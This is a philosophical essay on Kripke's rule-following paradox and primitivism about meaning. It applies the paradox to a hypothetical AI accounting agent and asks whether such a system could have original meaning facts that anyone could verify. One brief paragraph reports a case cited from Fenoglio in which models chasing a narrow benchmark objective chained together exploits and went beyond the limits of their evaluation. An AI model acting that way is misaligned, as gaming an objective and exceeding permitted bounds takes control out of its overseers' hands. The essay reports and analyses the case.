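# Whether AI systems could have primitive meaning facts, and whether anyone could verify them

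## The plus–quus problem and an AI system given an instruction

A meaning fact is a fact about what someone means by an expression or how they understand an instruction. Many philosophers of language hope to explain such facts through a speaker's behaviour, brain or surroundings. Primitivists hold that meaning facts exist but do not reduce to facts stated without notions of meaning or understanding. The standard example in this dispute comes from school arithmetic, but the same problem arises for an AI system given an instruction in ordinary words.

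Suppose a company runs an accounting agent, a language model with access to the company's books, and tells it to "add up the invoices". The agent has done this for a year, and clerks have confirmed that every total was the sum. No invoice in that year reached a million dollars. A different function gives the sum if every invoice is below a million dollars, and otherwise gives 5. The year's record fits this function as well as it fits addition. The two functions give different answers only when an invoice reaches a million dollars, as when a supplier bills for $1.2 million.

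The agent's specification is the written or trained-in statement of what it is meant to do. Here it consists of the company's instruction and whatever training shaped the agent for the job. The odd function is a rival reading of that specification, meaning an interpretation that agrees with the intended one in every case so far but differs in some other case. Rival readings are easy to produce, since moving the threshold to two million or changing the 5 to a 6 creates another. An auditor could, and probably should, give the agent an invoice for $1.2 million, but a correct total would rule out only the rivals whose threshold is at or below that amount.

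### Kripke's case

The invoice example adapts one from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke presented the argument as one that had struck him when reading Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. As Verheggen points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Kripke did not claim that his interpretation was accurate or endorse the views he set out. Philosophers therefore often credit those views to a composite figure called "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

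Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) Faced with 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that in the past she used "plus" for another function, "quus":

> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, then the answer that fits her past use is 5, and 125 is a mistake. Kripke agrees that this suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But he argues that if it is false, something about her must make it false. Her past sums cannot do so, because plus and quus give the same answer for each of them.

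The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which the answer 125 can be right. It is arithmetically right because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is also right about language, provided that "+" as this person used it stood for addition, which the sceptic disputes. Likewise, everyone agrees on the sum of the agent's invoices, but it remains an open question which function, if any, the agent takes "add up" to stand for.

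The problem also affects words that have nothing to do with numbers. Kripke imagines a word "tabair", which applies to any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair found there. If someone has never looked at furniture under the Eiffel Tower, their past use of "table" also fits "tabair". So "invoices" is as open to the problem as "add up", and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the plus–quus argument to language models in general.

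On the usual interpretation, the sceptic is asking what *makes it true* that the speaker meant plus, not how she can *know* that she did. He allows her perfect memory and, as Miller explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, grants unlimited access to everything she and her community have done or would do, and to her whole mental history. If someone with all this access still cannot identify the fact that she meant plus, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. The equivalent for the accounting agent would be an auditor who can see every log, weight and intermediate computation, and must still say which of these makes it true that the agent means addition.

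Hannah Ginsborg, whose contribution Verheggen summarises, rejects this interpretation. She thinks the problem starts with knowledge, because a speaker who cannot know that 125 is the right way to go on does not understand "+" and so means nothing by it. Miller, in the same volume, treats the questions about knowledge as only a way of presenting an argument about what exists. The difference matters more for a machine than for a person, since people generally take themselves to know what they mean. There might be no fact about how an AI system understands its instruction, or there might be one that nobody can find out, and an argument for one possibility does not by itself support the other.

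The sceptic asks about past meaning because he has to use words to state his doubt, and he can hardly do that while denying that they mean anything now. But if nothing settled what the speaker meant last year, nothing settles what she means today either.

### What an answer has to do

Kripke sets two demands on any fact offered in reply. First, it must pick out addition rather than quus or any similar function, and so fix the correct answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever thought about. Second, it must show why the speaker is justified in answering 125, and not just lucky to be right.

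Philosophers broadly accept the demand that the fact single out a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), even those who want to reduce meaning to something else and those who think this is impossible agree on it. The demand for justification is far more contested. Some take it to mean that anyone who means addition *ought* to answer 125, whatever she in fact does. Others take it to mean that the speaker's state of meaning addition must be what guides her and what she could cite to defend her answer. Still others deny that meaning carries any "ought" of its own.

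In the invoice case, the demand for justification requires a satisfactory account of meaning to distinguish two situations in which the agent reports a total of $5 on the day of the $1.2 million bill. If the agent had understood "add up" as addition, $5 is a mistake by its own standard as well as the company's. If it had understood "add up" as the rival function, it correctly carried out an instruction it had misunderstood.

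### The candidates that fail

Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, puts the sceptical argument in three steps. First, no facts about the speaker determine that her "+" means addition and not quaddition (the operation that "quus" stands for). Second, if no facts determine this, then it is not true that she means addition. So it is not true that she means addition. Nearly all of the argument is devoted to defending the first premise, which Kripke does by elimination. He considers the facts that people have offered, or might offer, and finds each inadequate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten such candidates.

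Past use goes at once, since the example was built to defeat it. The obvious next move is to say that the speaker learned a procedure and not just a list of sums. To add x and y, count out x marbles, count out y marbles, push the heaps together and count the lot. But "count" is one more word with a finite history. Perhaps she always meant "quount", which goes astray for large heaps. Any further rule that explains how to count will be open to the same treatment. A company that rewrites its one-line instruction as ten pages of procedure has not escaped this, because the ten pages consist of words which the agent must also understand in some way or other. (The ten pages may still be a good idea for other reasons.)

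Experiences also fail to settle whether a speaker means plus or quus. Suppose she has a distinctive feeling, like a headache, whenever she means addition. That feeling would not determine what to write after "68 + 57 =". A mental image, unlike the feeling, has some content, but she would still have to apply it to new cases, and she could do so in a quus-like way.

Simplicity looks more promising, because quus is plainly the more contrived function. Kripke replies that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses when there is already a fact for the hypotheses to be about, and the sceptic questions whether there is such a fact. Besides, speakers do not work out what they mean by weighing hypotheses about themselves. In 1983 David Lewis gave the idea a stronger form, arguing that addition is more eligible to be meant because it is an objectively more natural function than quaddition, which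 is "worse by a disjunction". On this view simplicity is part of what constitutes the meaning, so Kripke's reply about choosing between hypotheses no longer applies. Paul Boghossian objects that no single notion of naturalness obviously covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the view leaves unclear why speakers should have any special authority over what they mean.

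Another proposal is that the speaker is, or contains, a machine that embodies addition. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) sets out Kripke's objections to this, drawing mainly on a 1984 lecture. A real machine has limited storage, so it does not give the right output for every input, and it also breaks down. The claim that it computes the right function except when it malfunctions only makes sense relative to the program it is supposed to run, and for ordinary computers the designers' intentions settle which program that is. For example, accounting software that stores money as a count of cents in a signed 32-bit integer cannot hold more than $21,474,836.47, and on many systems a larger total wraps round to a negative number. Programmers call this a bug, but nothing in the circuits makes it one, because the machine, considered purely as a physical object, flawlessly computes addition-with-wraparound.

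### Dispositions

The most popular reply to the sceptic appeals to dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. A glass that sits in a cupboard for its whole life is still fragile, because it *would* shatter if struck. Similarly, a speaker who has never met 68 + 57 may still be disposed to answer 125 if asked. On the simplest version of this theory, to mean addition is to be disposed to respond to "x + y" with the sum.

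Dispositions improve on past use as an account of what the speaker means. They rule out quus as first defined, and they also rule out the million-dollar rival, provided that the agent would have given the right total had the large invoice arrived earlier. Kripke still has two objections about which function the speaker means, in addition to his complaint that a disposition concerns what she *will* say and not what she *should* say.

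People are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry, for example, will answer 28 to 19 + 19. The sensible description is that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if she means whatever function her responses trace out, then she means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. A theory that identifies meaning with dispositions therefore seems to rule out systematic error. The same difficulty arises for an accounting agent that always leaves out credit notes, which are invoices with a negative amount. Its dispositions fit both the description that it is adding up all the invoices and making mistakes, and the description that it is correctly adding up only the positive ones.

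Defenders of dispositional accounts reply that only responses under normal conditions should count, when the speaker is sober, rested and undisturbed. Jared Warren's 2020 version requires a stable tendency to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a speaker with this tendency might mean something quus-like and keep making mistakes in applying it. Adding the condition that the speaker means addition in normal conditions would exclude this case, but it would make the account circular.

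The other objection is that a speaker's dispositions don't cover every case. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum or any other answer. The sceptic therefore redefines his function as "skaddition", which agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for the speaker to handle and gives 5 for the rest. Everything she has done or would ever do is compatible with her meaning skaddition. An AI system also has cases it could never process as it now stands, such as a sum of two numbers with more digits than its memory can hold. With more memory it could handle longer numbers, but some would still be too long. Because the agent cannot process these cases, nobody can test it on them, whereas an auditor can test it on a million-dollar invoice.

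A defender of the dispositional view can say that a speaker would give the sum of very large numbers if she had a big enough brain and a long enough life. Kripke thinks this fails however one spells it out. If we describe the enlargement in physical terms, nobody knows what she would answer, and she might go mad. If we describe it as giving her the means to carry out her intentions about large numbers, we assume that she has the right intentions, which is what we were trying to explain. Simon Blackburn tried to soften the problem by pointing out that a glass on Earth is disposed to break even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian replies that a glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same sort of glass, while a woman with a brain the size of the universe would not be the same sort of woman. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess,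 but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to become world champion now.

Some philosophers still defend dispositional theories. In the volume that Verheggen introduces, Henry Jackman argues that Kripke was wrong to tie the meaning of each word to its own set of dispositions, because meaning depends on a speaker's use of language as a whole. But many philosophers have concluded from the objections that no dispositional theory will work.

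### The candidate left over

If every candidate fails, the sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion insane and intolerable. Following Wittgenstein, as he reads him, he stops looking for a fact and instead describes when a community may properly *say* that someone means addition, which is roughly when her answers agree with theirs often enough. Philosophers who want to keep the facts, but have given up on reducing them to use, dispositions or anything similar, can say that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state of its own kind, neither a feeling nor a disposition. Kripke discusses this proposal in about three pages. He concedes that it may in a sense be irrefutable, but he finds it desperate and the state itself mysterious.

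On this proposal, there may be a primitive fact that the accounting agent understands "add up" as addition, beyond all its totals and all its circuitry. Could such a system be in that state, and if it were, could the company tell?

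## What it means to call meaning facts primitive

Philosophers who call meaning primitive have made at least four different claims:

- Nobody can analyse the concept of meaning in terms that leave meaning out.
- The property of meaning addition is not identical with any physical or dispositional property, including those that science has yet to discover.
- Meaning does not supervene on physical facts. Two speakers could be physically alike, in physically identical surroundings, and still mean different things.
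- We can explain meaning only from within, using notions of meaning and understanding that we already have.

The choice between them affects what could count as evidence about the accounting agent. If the concept merely resists analysis, the agent's understanding of "add up" might still be a physical property that engineers could look for. But if meaning fails to supervene on physical facts, two copies of the agent could have identical weights and give identical answers even though only one understood "add up" as addition.

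Meaning supervenes on physical facts if meaning cannot differ without some physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supervenience illustrates this with a perfect forgery of a Vermeer. A copy that matches the painting's microphysical properties also matches its arrangement of colours and shapes, because that arrangement cannot differ unless something microphysical does. The forgery is still not by Vermeer, so who painted a canvas does not supervene on its microphysical properties.

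Anyone who denies supervenience must also deny identity, since a property cannot vary independently of itself, and anyone who denies identity must also reject analysis. But someone can reject analysis and still accept identity, or deny identity and still accept supervenience. The claim about explaining meaning from within is harder to place in this order, because it concerns what we can explain and people combine it with different views about supervenience.

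### The concept and the property

In 1997 the philosopher Scott Soames argued that Kripke's argument overlooks the difference between analysing a concept and identifying a property. *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (Boghossian 2015) explains this objection. Kripke argues that if a speaker meant addition, then either facts that do not themselves involve meaning determined that she did, or her meaning addition was a primitive fact. He rejects both options and concludes that there was no fact that she meant addition. Soames replies that "determine" can mean two things.

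Facts determine meaning *a priori* if someone who knew them could work out what the speaker meant by reasoning alone. Facts determine meaning *necessarily* if they could not have held without the speaker meaning what she did, whether or not anyone could work this out by reasoning alone. For example, whatever is H₂O is necessarily water, but chemists had to discover this and could not have worked it out by reflecting on the word "water".

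Kripke argues that other facts do not determine meaning facts and that meaning facts are not primitive. Soames objects that "determine" has two senses, and neither makes both steps work. He grants that Kripke has good grounds for denying that other facts determine meaning a priori. But in that sense, calling a fact "primitive" only means that its concept has no analysis, and Kripke gives no reason to think that meaning facts could not be like that. In the other sense, it is more plausible that meaning facts are not primitive, but Kripke has not shown that physical facts fail to determine them.

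This leaves room for a very mild primitivism, on which the concept of meaning has no analysis but meaning addition by "plus" is still a physical property that science has yet to identify. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that the goodness of an act just is its tendency to produce happiness, without supposing that this is what "good" means.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, defended the stronger view that meaning is real, irreducible to anything else, and independent of anyone's judgement about it. The last point separates him from Crispin Wright, who holds that a speaker's best judgement determines what she intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian's primitivism is about the contents of thoughts, and he finds it implausible for the meanings of words.

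Kripke's objection that a primitive state of meaning would be mysterious applies to this view. He asks how a speaker could be confident that she is in the state if it is neither a feeling nor a disposition. Boghossian replies that Kripke needs an argument that meaning properties are inherently odd, and never gives one. Colin McGinn adds that Kripke was happy to leave meaning unreduced in his earlier work. These are fair replies to the charge that a primitive state could not exist, but they do not explain how anyone knows that she is in it.

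### What explains a disposition

Boghossian's 2015 chapter contains an argument that meaning addition by "+" cannot be a disposition. Suppose a woman sees "68 + 57 = ?" on a blackboard, finds herself ready to say 125, and keeps quiet. She has the disposition to say 125 even though she doesn't act on it, and she has it partly because she means addition by "+". Nothing can explain itself, so if what she means explains her disposition, the two are not the same thing.

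Presenting the identity as a scientific discovery does not avoid the problem. If water is H₂O, whatever we explain by citing water we can also explain by citing H₂O, usually in more depth. If meaning addition were a disposition, citing the disposition should explain everything that citing the meaning explains, including the disposition itself.

I think a defender of dispositions has a decent answer.

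Meaning addition could be a broad disposition to give sums, and her readiness to say 125 could be a narrow one. Broad dispositions often explain narrow ones. A man's general aversion to risk, for example, can explain why he is inclined to turn down a particular investment. Boghossian would have to say that her meaning addition also explains the broad disposition, which sounds right to many people but is what his opponents deny. The argument also doesn't affect someone who identifies meaning addition with the brain state underlying the disposition, since that state does explain it.

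Another of his arguments counts against identifying meaning addition with a tendency to give the sum under ideal conditions, even if scientists are left to find out what those conditions are. For people, they presumably include rest and quiet. But Jabba the Hutt, the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, might do his best arithmetic amid noise and harsh lighting after a sleepless night. If meaning addition were a tendency to give sums under conditions that suit humans, Jabba could not mean addition, which is hard to believe. The same reasoning also counts against identifying it with a state of human neurons. Jabba and a human could share a more abstract property, such as running a certain program, but that brings back the question of what makes it *that* program.

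### Numbers out of reach

Supervenience is a much weaker claim than identity. It allows Jabba and the bookkeeper to mean addition because of quite different dispositions, and it does not require dispositions to explain everything that meanings explain. Boghossian accepts that his arguments so far do not refute it. He then argues against it using numbers too long for the speaker to take in, for which skaddition and addition give different answers.

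Someone who read one digit a second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would get through about 3.2 billion digits, so a number with four billion digits is out of reach for her in ordinary numerals. She can write some enormous numbers briefly as powers of ten. But that only moves the limit, and she has to define powers using words whose meaning is already settled. Now choose an out-of-reach number N, and let quus-N be the version of skaddition that departs from addition once either number reaches N. There are infinitely many functions like this, one for each choice of N. The argument then runs as follows:

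1. Suppose that only natural facts fix what the speaker means by "+", and that the relevant natural facts are her dispositions.
2. She has no disposition to answer sums that involve N or anything larger.
3. Addition and quus-N give different answers only for those sums.
4. Her dispositions therefore fit quus-N exactly as well as they fit addition.
5. If her dispositions alone fix what she means, nothing makes it addition rather than quus-N.

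Boghossian concludes only that if natural facts alone fix what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. He does not claim to have proved that meaning is primitive. Someone could accept his argument and decide that "+" has no fully determinate meaning. A primitivist holds that "+" does have a determinate meaning and denies that natural facts alone fix it.

C. B. Martin and John Heil resist the step about what the speaker is disposed to do, because a thing can have a disposition that it would never display. A fragile glass stays fragile even if a sorcerer is waiting to make it unbreakable the moment anyone drops it. Perhaps the speaker is likewise disposed to add four-billion-digit numbers, but something always stops her. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird point out that the sorcerer is outside the glass, while the limits that stop the speaker belong to her own mind.

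Martin and Heil also suggest separating the rule from the materials it works on. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a tape, a head that reads and writes, and a table of instructions. The table alone determines which function the machine computes, so running out of tape does not change the function. Similarly, if one part of the speaker's brain held the instructions for adding and another part held the numbers, she would be set up to treat numbers of every size in the same way, even though some would be too large for her memory.

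This is probably the best reply available for arithmetic, though it is unclear what the two parts would be for a word like "water". Boghossian answers that the part of the brain which holds the rule is also a physical thing that will eventually fail, and that we can still ask which rule it holds. The physics alone does not settle this, as with the accounting software that wraps round. Boghossian borrows a simpler case from Edward Stabler, a wire that passes on 57 pulses and then fails. We would normally say that it computed the identity function, whose output is the same as its input, until it broke. But an engineer who wanted a device that cuts out after 57 pulses would say that it had worked perfectly. Any function the wire computes is therefore an example of derived intentionality, because its pulses stand for numbers only if somebody intends them to. We cannot use the speaker's own intentions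 in the same way to explain which rule her brain holds, because those intentions are what we were trying to account for.

Other natural facts do not help much either. A speaker's habits of checking and correcting her answers stop at the same numbers as the answers do. Causal contact with the world may help to fix what "water" refers to, but nobody has causal contact with the addition function. She could defer to experts, but they also die, so their answers are limited too. Evolution looks more promising, and Tyler Burge combines it with his own primitivism. According to Reiland's *Rule-Following II* (2024), Burge treats representation as a basic, irreducible notion of psychology and holds that evolution equipped minds to represent bodies rather than some gerrymandered alternative. That may explain how we represent bodies, but it is hard to see how any of our ancestors could have benefited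 from being right about a number with four billion digits. David Lewis's appeal to natural functions is the only proposal here that does not stop at N, and Boghossian has a separate objection to it.

He leaves it open whether the argument extends to words such as "dog" and "green". There are finitely many dogs, but "dog" applies to every possible dog and nothing else, so its meaning covers infinitely many cases. The argument still looks weaker for these words, because a speaker who met a dog on a distant planet would presumably call it a dog, whereas she would die before hearing the end of a question about N. The argument therefore applies more strongly to "add up" than to "invoices".

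### Whether explanation can stop with dispositions

Paul Horwich offers a way to keep supervenience. Explanations come to an end somewhere, and perhaps dispositions like the speaker's determine that she means addition, with no further reason why. On this reply, the finitude argument tacitly requires an explanation where none is needed.

Boghossian agrees that explanation might stop at such a principle, but he thinks we can still judge whether a particular principle is believable. He draws a comparison with a dispute about vagueness. Timothy Williamson holds that every vague word has an exact boundary which we cannot know, and that facts about speakers and their surroundings fix it. Stephen Schiffer objects with the case of a photographer who says "Stand over there!" On Williamson's view, the photographer has picked out an exact region, down to the last fraction of a millimetre, and it is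 hard to believe that anything about him could have determined that region. Boghossian finds it equally hard to believe that a speaker's dispositions pick out addition.

Boghossian also draws a strange consequence from the idea that a speaker means addition because her dispositions match addition for every sum within reach. If that is so, everyone with those dispositions means addition, and anyone who meant quus-N would need different ones. But people have dispositions only about sums within reach, where quus-N and addition agree. To mean quus-N, a person would have to give answers that are *wrong* by the standard of quus-N. That is absurd, so no human being could mean quus-N by an undefined symbol, though people could still introduce it by definition, as above. He asks what could make addition so special that every thought close to it counts as a thought about addition.

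A defender of supervenience can accept this consequence, though it is uncomfortable. Lewis's followers can reply that addition is the more natural function. The consequence also follows only if dispositions are the only facts that matter to meaning. If facts about the brain count separately, two people could share all their dispositions about sums but mean different things because they differ physically. The finitude argument makes it seem arbitrary that dispositions select addition, but it doesn't give an example of two physically identical people who mean different things.

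### Whether duplicates could differ

Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor tried to supply such cases in their 2012 paper "Semantic Sovereignty". Gasparri, who opposes them, writes in *Semantic Supervenience* (2021) that they adapted well-known arguments about consciousness. Some philosophers say they can conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious, and infer that consciousness does not supervene on the physical. Kearns and Magidor describe pairs of worlds alike in every respect except what words or thoughts mean. If such a pair is conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then meaning does not supervene on everything else.

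Many philosophers reject the step from conceivable to possible. Gasparri grants it for the sake of argument and still thinks the case fails. He also points out that giving up supervenience has an unwelcome consequence, since there could then be a particle-for-particle replica of our world in which "water" refers to liquid metal, Easter eggs, or nothing at all.

One of his examples shows why some swaps of meaning are harder to conceive than they seem. In it, another world is supposed to be just like ours except that "blue" means red and "red" means blue. If Rebecca is shown a blue mug and asked to write down its colour, she writes "blue" in our world and "red" in the other. The ink marks differ, so the worlds are not duplicates. This test works well for colours, but it would not work for addition and quus-N, because nobody can show Rebecca an out-of-reach sum. A primitivist who wants duplicates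 that differ in meaning should therefore look to out-of-reach cases.

Such a primitivist has a problem with explanation, however. Duplicates behave alike and have the same dispositions, so if one means addition and the other means quus-N, that difference doesn't affect anything they do. Meaning can still explain use, since two different causes can have the same effect. But the part of a meaning fact that goes beyond the physical facts explains none of the speaker's behaviour.

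The dispute also depends on which facts the duplicates have to share. Gasparri includes all non-semantic facts, even those about invisible ectoplasm, if there is any. Meaning might supervene on all of these facts without supervening on the physical facts alone. Suppose a man hears a song and says "This makes me feel so good!", and his physical duplicate, who has no experiences, makes the same sounds. The man's remark is true of his experience, and the duplicate's is not. Even if this example works, it derives the difference in meaning from a difference in consciousness, so it does not support the idea that meaning is independent of all non-semantic facts.

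Hattiangadi (2017) gives a different argument, based on names. She assumes that, besides qualities such as height and mass, there are properties like *being Socrates*, which nobody else could have however similar he was. If a perfect replica had lived Socrates's life in his place, the name "Socrates" would have referred to a different man, though every quality in the world would have been the same. Meaning therefore does not supervene on qualities alone. Defenders of supervenience can reply that facts about who is who also count, but Hattiangadi argues that they then face a dilemma. Whether or not the reply works, the Socrates example doesn't show whether duplicates could differ in whether they mean addition.

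### Explaining meaning from within

Barry Stroud and John McDowell think it is a mistake to search for a fact underlying meaning. For Stroud, any description of how people use a word that is full enough to fix its meaning must already use the idea of meaning. We can say that "red" means red because we use it to mean red, but we cannot explain this in more basic terms. Child (2024), in *Following according to a rule is FUNDAMENTAL to our language-game*, similarly does not find it unsatisfactory that we lack a non-circular account of following a rule.

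McDowell distinguishes two levels of describing speech. We can report that a woman *said that* the postbox was red, or only that she made the sound "the postbox is red". He calls reports of what she said "bedrock" and holds that no description from below bedrock captures what anyone means. This gives him a reply to Kripke, who objects to every primitivist that he cannot conceive of a finite state of a speaker that one could not interpret in a quus-like way. McDowell answers that this treats understanding like a signpost in the mind, which the speaker must interpret before she can follow it. If she does not interpret her understanding of "+", there is no quus-like interpretation to rule out.

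Opponents may feel that this dodges the question. Even if the speaker interprets nothing, 125 is right and 5 is wrong, and it seems fair to ask what makes that so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to Stroud. But someone who explains meaning from within can still offer an answer. Claudine Verheggen argues that a person can have a language only if she has interacted with someone else and with a world they share. This is a substantial condition on meaning, even though it does not reduce meaning to anything else.

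William Child (2019), in *Meaning, Use, and Supervenience*, also tries to say something informative about rules, using Wittgenstein's example of one chimpanzee that scratches a figure in the earth and another that then scratches a row of copies. If this happens only once, neither has given or followed a rule. If there is teaching and imitation, with rewards and failed attempts, and the pupil can eventually continue patterns it has never seen, we would probably say that the chimpanzees are following rules. This account describes the surroundings a rule needs, but it is not reductive, because the crucial activities involve treating actions as correct or incorrect, and that notion is no more basic than following a rule.

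Child holds that facts about meaning do not reduce to other facts but do supervene on them, so two worlds alike in all other respects must be alike in meaning. These other facts include the behaviour of the whole community, the physical environment and, if there are any, facts about which properties are natural. Two speakers who are alike internally could therefore mean different things if they lived in different communities.

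McDowell is wary of supervenience because it seems to make present meaning depend on future behaviour. Suppose a friend who now uses "table" as we do starts using it bizarrely next year. She might have changed what she means by it, in which case we do understand her now. But if what she means today depended on everything she will ever say, her later behaviour would show that we had never understood her. Child replies that her present meaning depends on her present dispositions. For example, two pupils may both claim to know how to continue 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and both get stuck, although one of them was disposed to write 41 when she spoke and the other never was. This answers McDowell's worry, but it makes Child rely on dispositions, so he needs the other facts on his list, perhaps those about naturalness, to account for numbers beyond a speaker's reach.

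Critics also charge that primitivism cannot account for the normative side of meaning. According to *Semantic primitivism and normativity (2001)*, a primitivist who says only that irreducible meaning facts exist has not answered the sceptic. One who also explains how we know these facts can account for their role in practice only by siding with theories that reduce meaning to use. Boghossian would reject part of this demand because he doubts that meaning is normative in any strict sense. Using a word incorrectly may just be applying it to something outside its extension. But he sees a difficulty for his own side in explaining how a speaker's understanding guides her. If she must infer what a rule requires, and inference is itself rule-following, she needs another rule for the inference, and so on without end. Alexander Miller replies that a trained speaker applies the rule directly, without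 inference. Reiland thinks that the demand for guidance applies to the use of language but not to thought in general, because not every thought can be something we do intentionally. If that is right, a primitivism about the contents of thoughts, like Boghossian's in 1989, largely escapes the charge.

Martin Kusch doubts that some of these philosophers disagree with the sceptic. Boghossian, McDowell, Philip Pettit and Wright all present primitivism as an answer to him, but Kusch argues that at least three of the four have abandoned the view he attacks, that a state of the individual speaker determines in advance how she should use a word. Kusch regards Kripke's own sceptical solution as a kind of primitivism, and thinks that their views are closer to it than they suppose. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Semantic Factualism*, Šumonja (2021) similarly reads Kripke as holding that there are facts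 about what people mean simply because we ordinarily say that there are, and that these facts do not explain what anyone does with words. If Kusch is right, some primitivists are defending our ordinary talk about meaning and are not committed to a hidden state that someone might try to detect.

| Version of primitivism | Can physical duplicates differ in meaning? | Does meaning help explain use? |
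|---|---|---|
| The concept of meaning has no analysis in other terms (Soames leaves room for this) | Not if meaning is identical with a physical property; otherwise left open | Yes, if it is identical with a property that explains use; otherwise left open |
| The property is not identical with any physical or dispositional property (Boghossian, 1989) | Left open, since supervenience does not require identity | Yes, and it explains dispositions as well as answers, according to the 2015 argument |
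| Meaning does not supervene on physical facts (Kearns and Magidor; also Boghossian, 2015, if meaning is determinate) | Yes | It can, but the difference between the duplicates explains nothing that they do |
| We can explain meaning only from within (Stroud, McDowell, Child) | No for whole worlds, according to Child; McDowell doubts supervenience | Yes, in explanations that already mention meaning; no, on the view that Šumonja finds in Kripke |

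## Whether an AI system could have primitive meaning facts

The view that meaning facts are primitive does not settle who has them, and neither do the sceptical arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Boghossian's 1990 observation that these arguments rely on features of content, not of the things that have it, so they apply to anything said to have content. If a primitive fact makes it true that a human bookkeeper means addition by "add up", a philosopher who thinks the accounting agent lacks such a fact needs a further reason. Primitivists and their allies have proposed several further conditions on meaning, and some would be much harder for a language model to meet than others.

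Part of the answer depends on whether thought or language is more fundamental. On the view that the Encyclopedia names after Paul Grice, words get their meaning from thoughts, so the agent's word "total" could mean something only if the agent had thoughts for it to express. On the view named after Wilfrid Sellars, thoughts get their content from language, so a system that really used a language might come to have thoughts that way. On Donald Davidson's view, neither explains the other. Sellars's view suits a language model best, since such a model learns mostly from text.

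### Original and derived intentionality

A state has *original* intentionality if it is about something in its own right. It has *derived* intentionality if it is about something only because a designer or user intends it to be. The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs because the shopper uses it that way, whereas her thought that she has run out of eggs does not seem to depend on anyone else's intention. Many people suspect that a language model's outputs have derived intentionality, like the words on the list.

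The best-known argument for this concerns malfunction. Edward Stabler's wire, mentioned above, comes from a 1987 paper in which he tried to defend machines against Kripke. Stabler proposed a test, quoted by Boghossian, that a device computes a function if it would give the right value for any input, provided it kept working normally for long enough. The wire computes the identity function by this test, because it would pass on a 58th pulse if it kept conducting.

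The difficulty is the word "normally". If an engineer wanted the wire to cut out after 57 pulses, carrying a 58th would be a malfunction. Stabler accepted that we have to specify the conditions of normal operation before we can say what a system computes, and added that the intended conditions are usually obvious. Boghossian points out that Stabler therefore agrees completely with Kripke.

It is less clear whose intentions play this role for a language model. Nobody chooses its individual weights. Developers choose the training data and the objective, then adjust the result until it performs acceptably, and the company adds its own instruction. The developers and the company might want different things. Suppose the developers trained the agent to leave out any bill that looks like a duplicate, while the company wanted every bill included. A total that omits such a bill would be correct relative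 to the developers' intentions and a malfunction relative to the company's. Derived content also cannot be more definite than the intentions it comes from. Feser (2013) observes in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* that consulting the programmer only raises the question of whether the programmer had addition or quaddition in mind.

If a model has only derived content, however, it cannot misunderstand its specification. The agent's states stand for a function only because people intend them to, and those people intended addition. So when a $1.2 million bill arrives and the agent reports a total of $5, it has malfunctioned, like a calculator with a stuck key. It has not taken "add up" to mean the rival function. By the same reasoning, its correct totals over the previous year were not a sign that it had understood.

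Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, discusses a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models pursuing a narrow benchmark objective chained together exploits and went beyond the boundary of their evaluation. In his view, the models optimised the goal people had given them, by a route nobody had specified, and did not adopt a goal of their own. He classes this as a failure of human design.

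If the argument about malfunction showed that no machine has original intentionality, it would show the same about brains, because the same question arises about the rule that a brain holds. Boghossian instead uses the argument to show that comparing a person to a computer cannot explain how she means addition.

Having derived content does not prevent a system from also having original content. Suppose two spies agree that if the waiter says "good evening", their meeting is off. His greeting then means to the spies that the meeting is off, but he still means it as a greeting. Similarly, an agent to which developers assign a function may or may not also understand something by "add up".

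Some philosophers hope that evolution defines normal operation for a brain, and training might do the same for a model. Training keeps the weights that produced good answers, so perhaps normal operation is whatever the weights were selected for. This would help rule out the million-dollar rival if the training data contained large sums. But Boghossian's objection to the evolutionary proposal applies roughly equally to models, because no training example contains a number too long for the model to process.

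### Immaterial thought

A more direct argument against machines comes from the American philosopher James Ross. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, summarises it as follows:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. Therefore, no formal thinking is a physical process.

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, uses "formal thinking" to mean activities such as adding, squaring, or inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". He defends the first premise by asking what would follow if it were false. A valid form of inference never leads from truth to falsehood, whatever the statements. If it were indeterminate whether someone was reasoning in that form or in another that sometimes fails, her reasoning would not be valid. Ross concludes that the whole form must be present in the single case. When she squares 4, she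 is doing something that would give the square of any number, although most numbers are too long for her to square. Ross treats limits of memory and lifespan as accidents that do not affect what she is doing. She can also make a mistake and still be adding rather than guessing or estimating.

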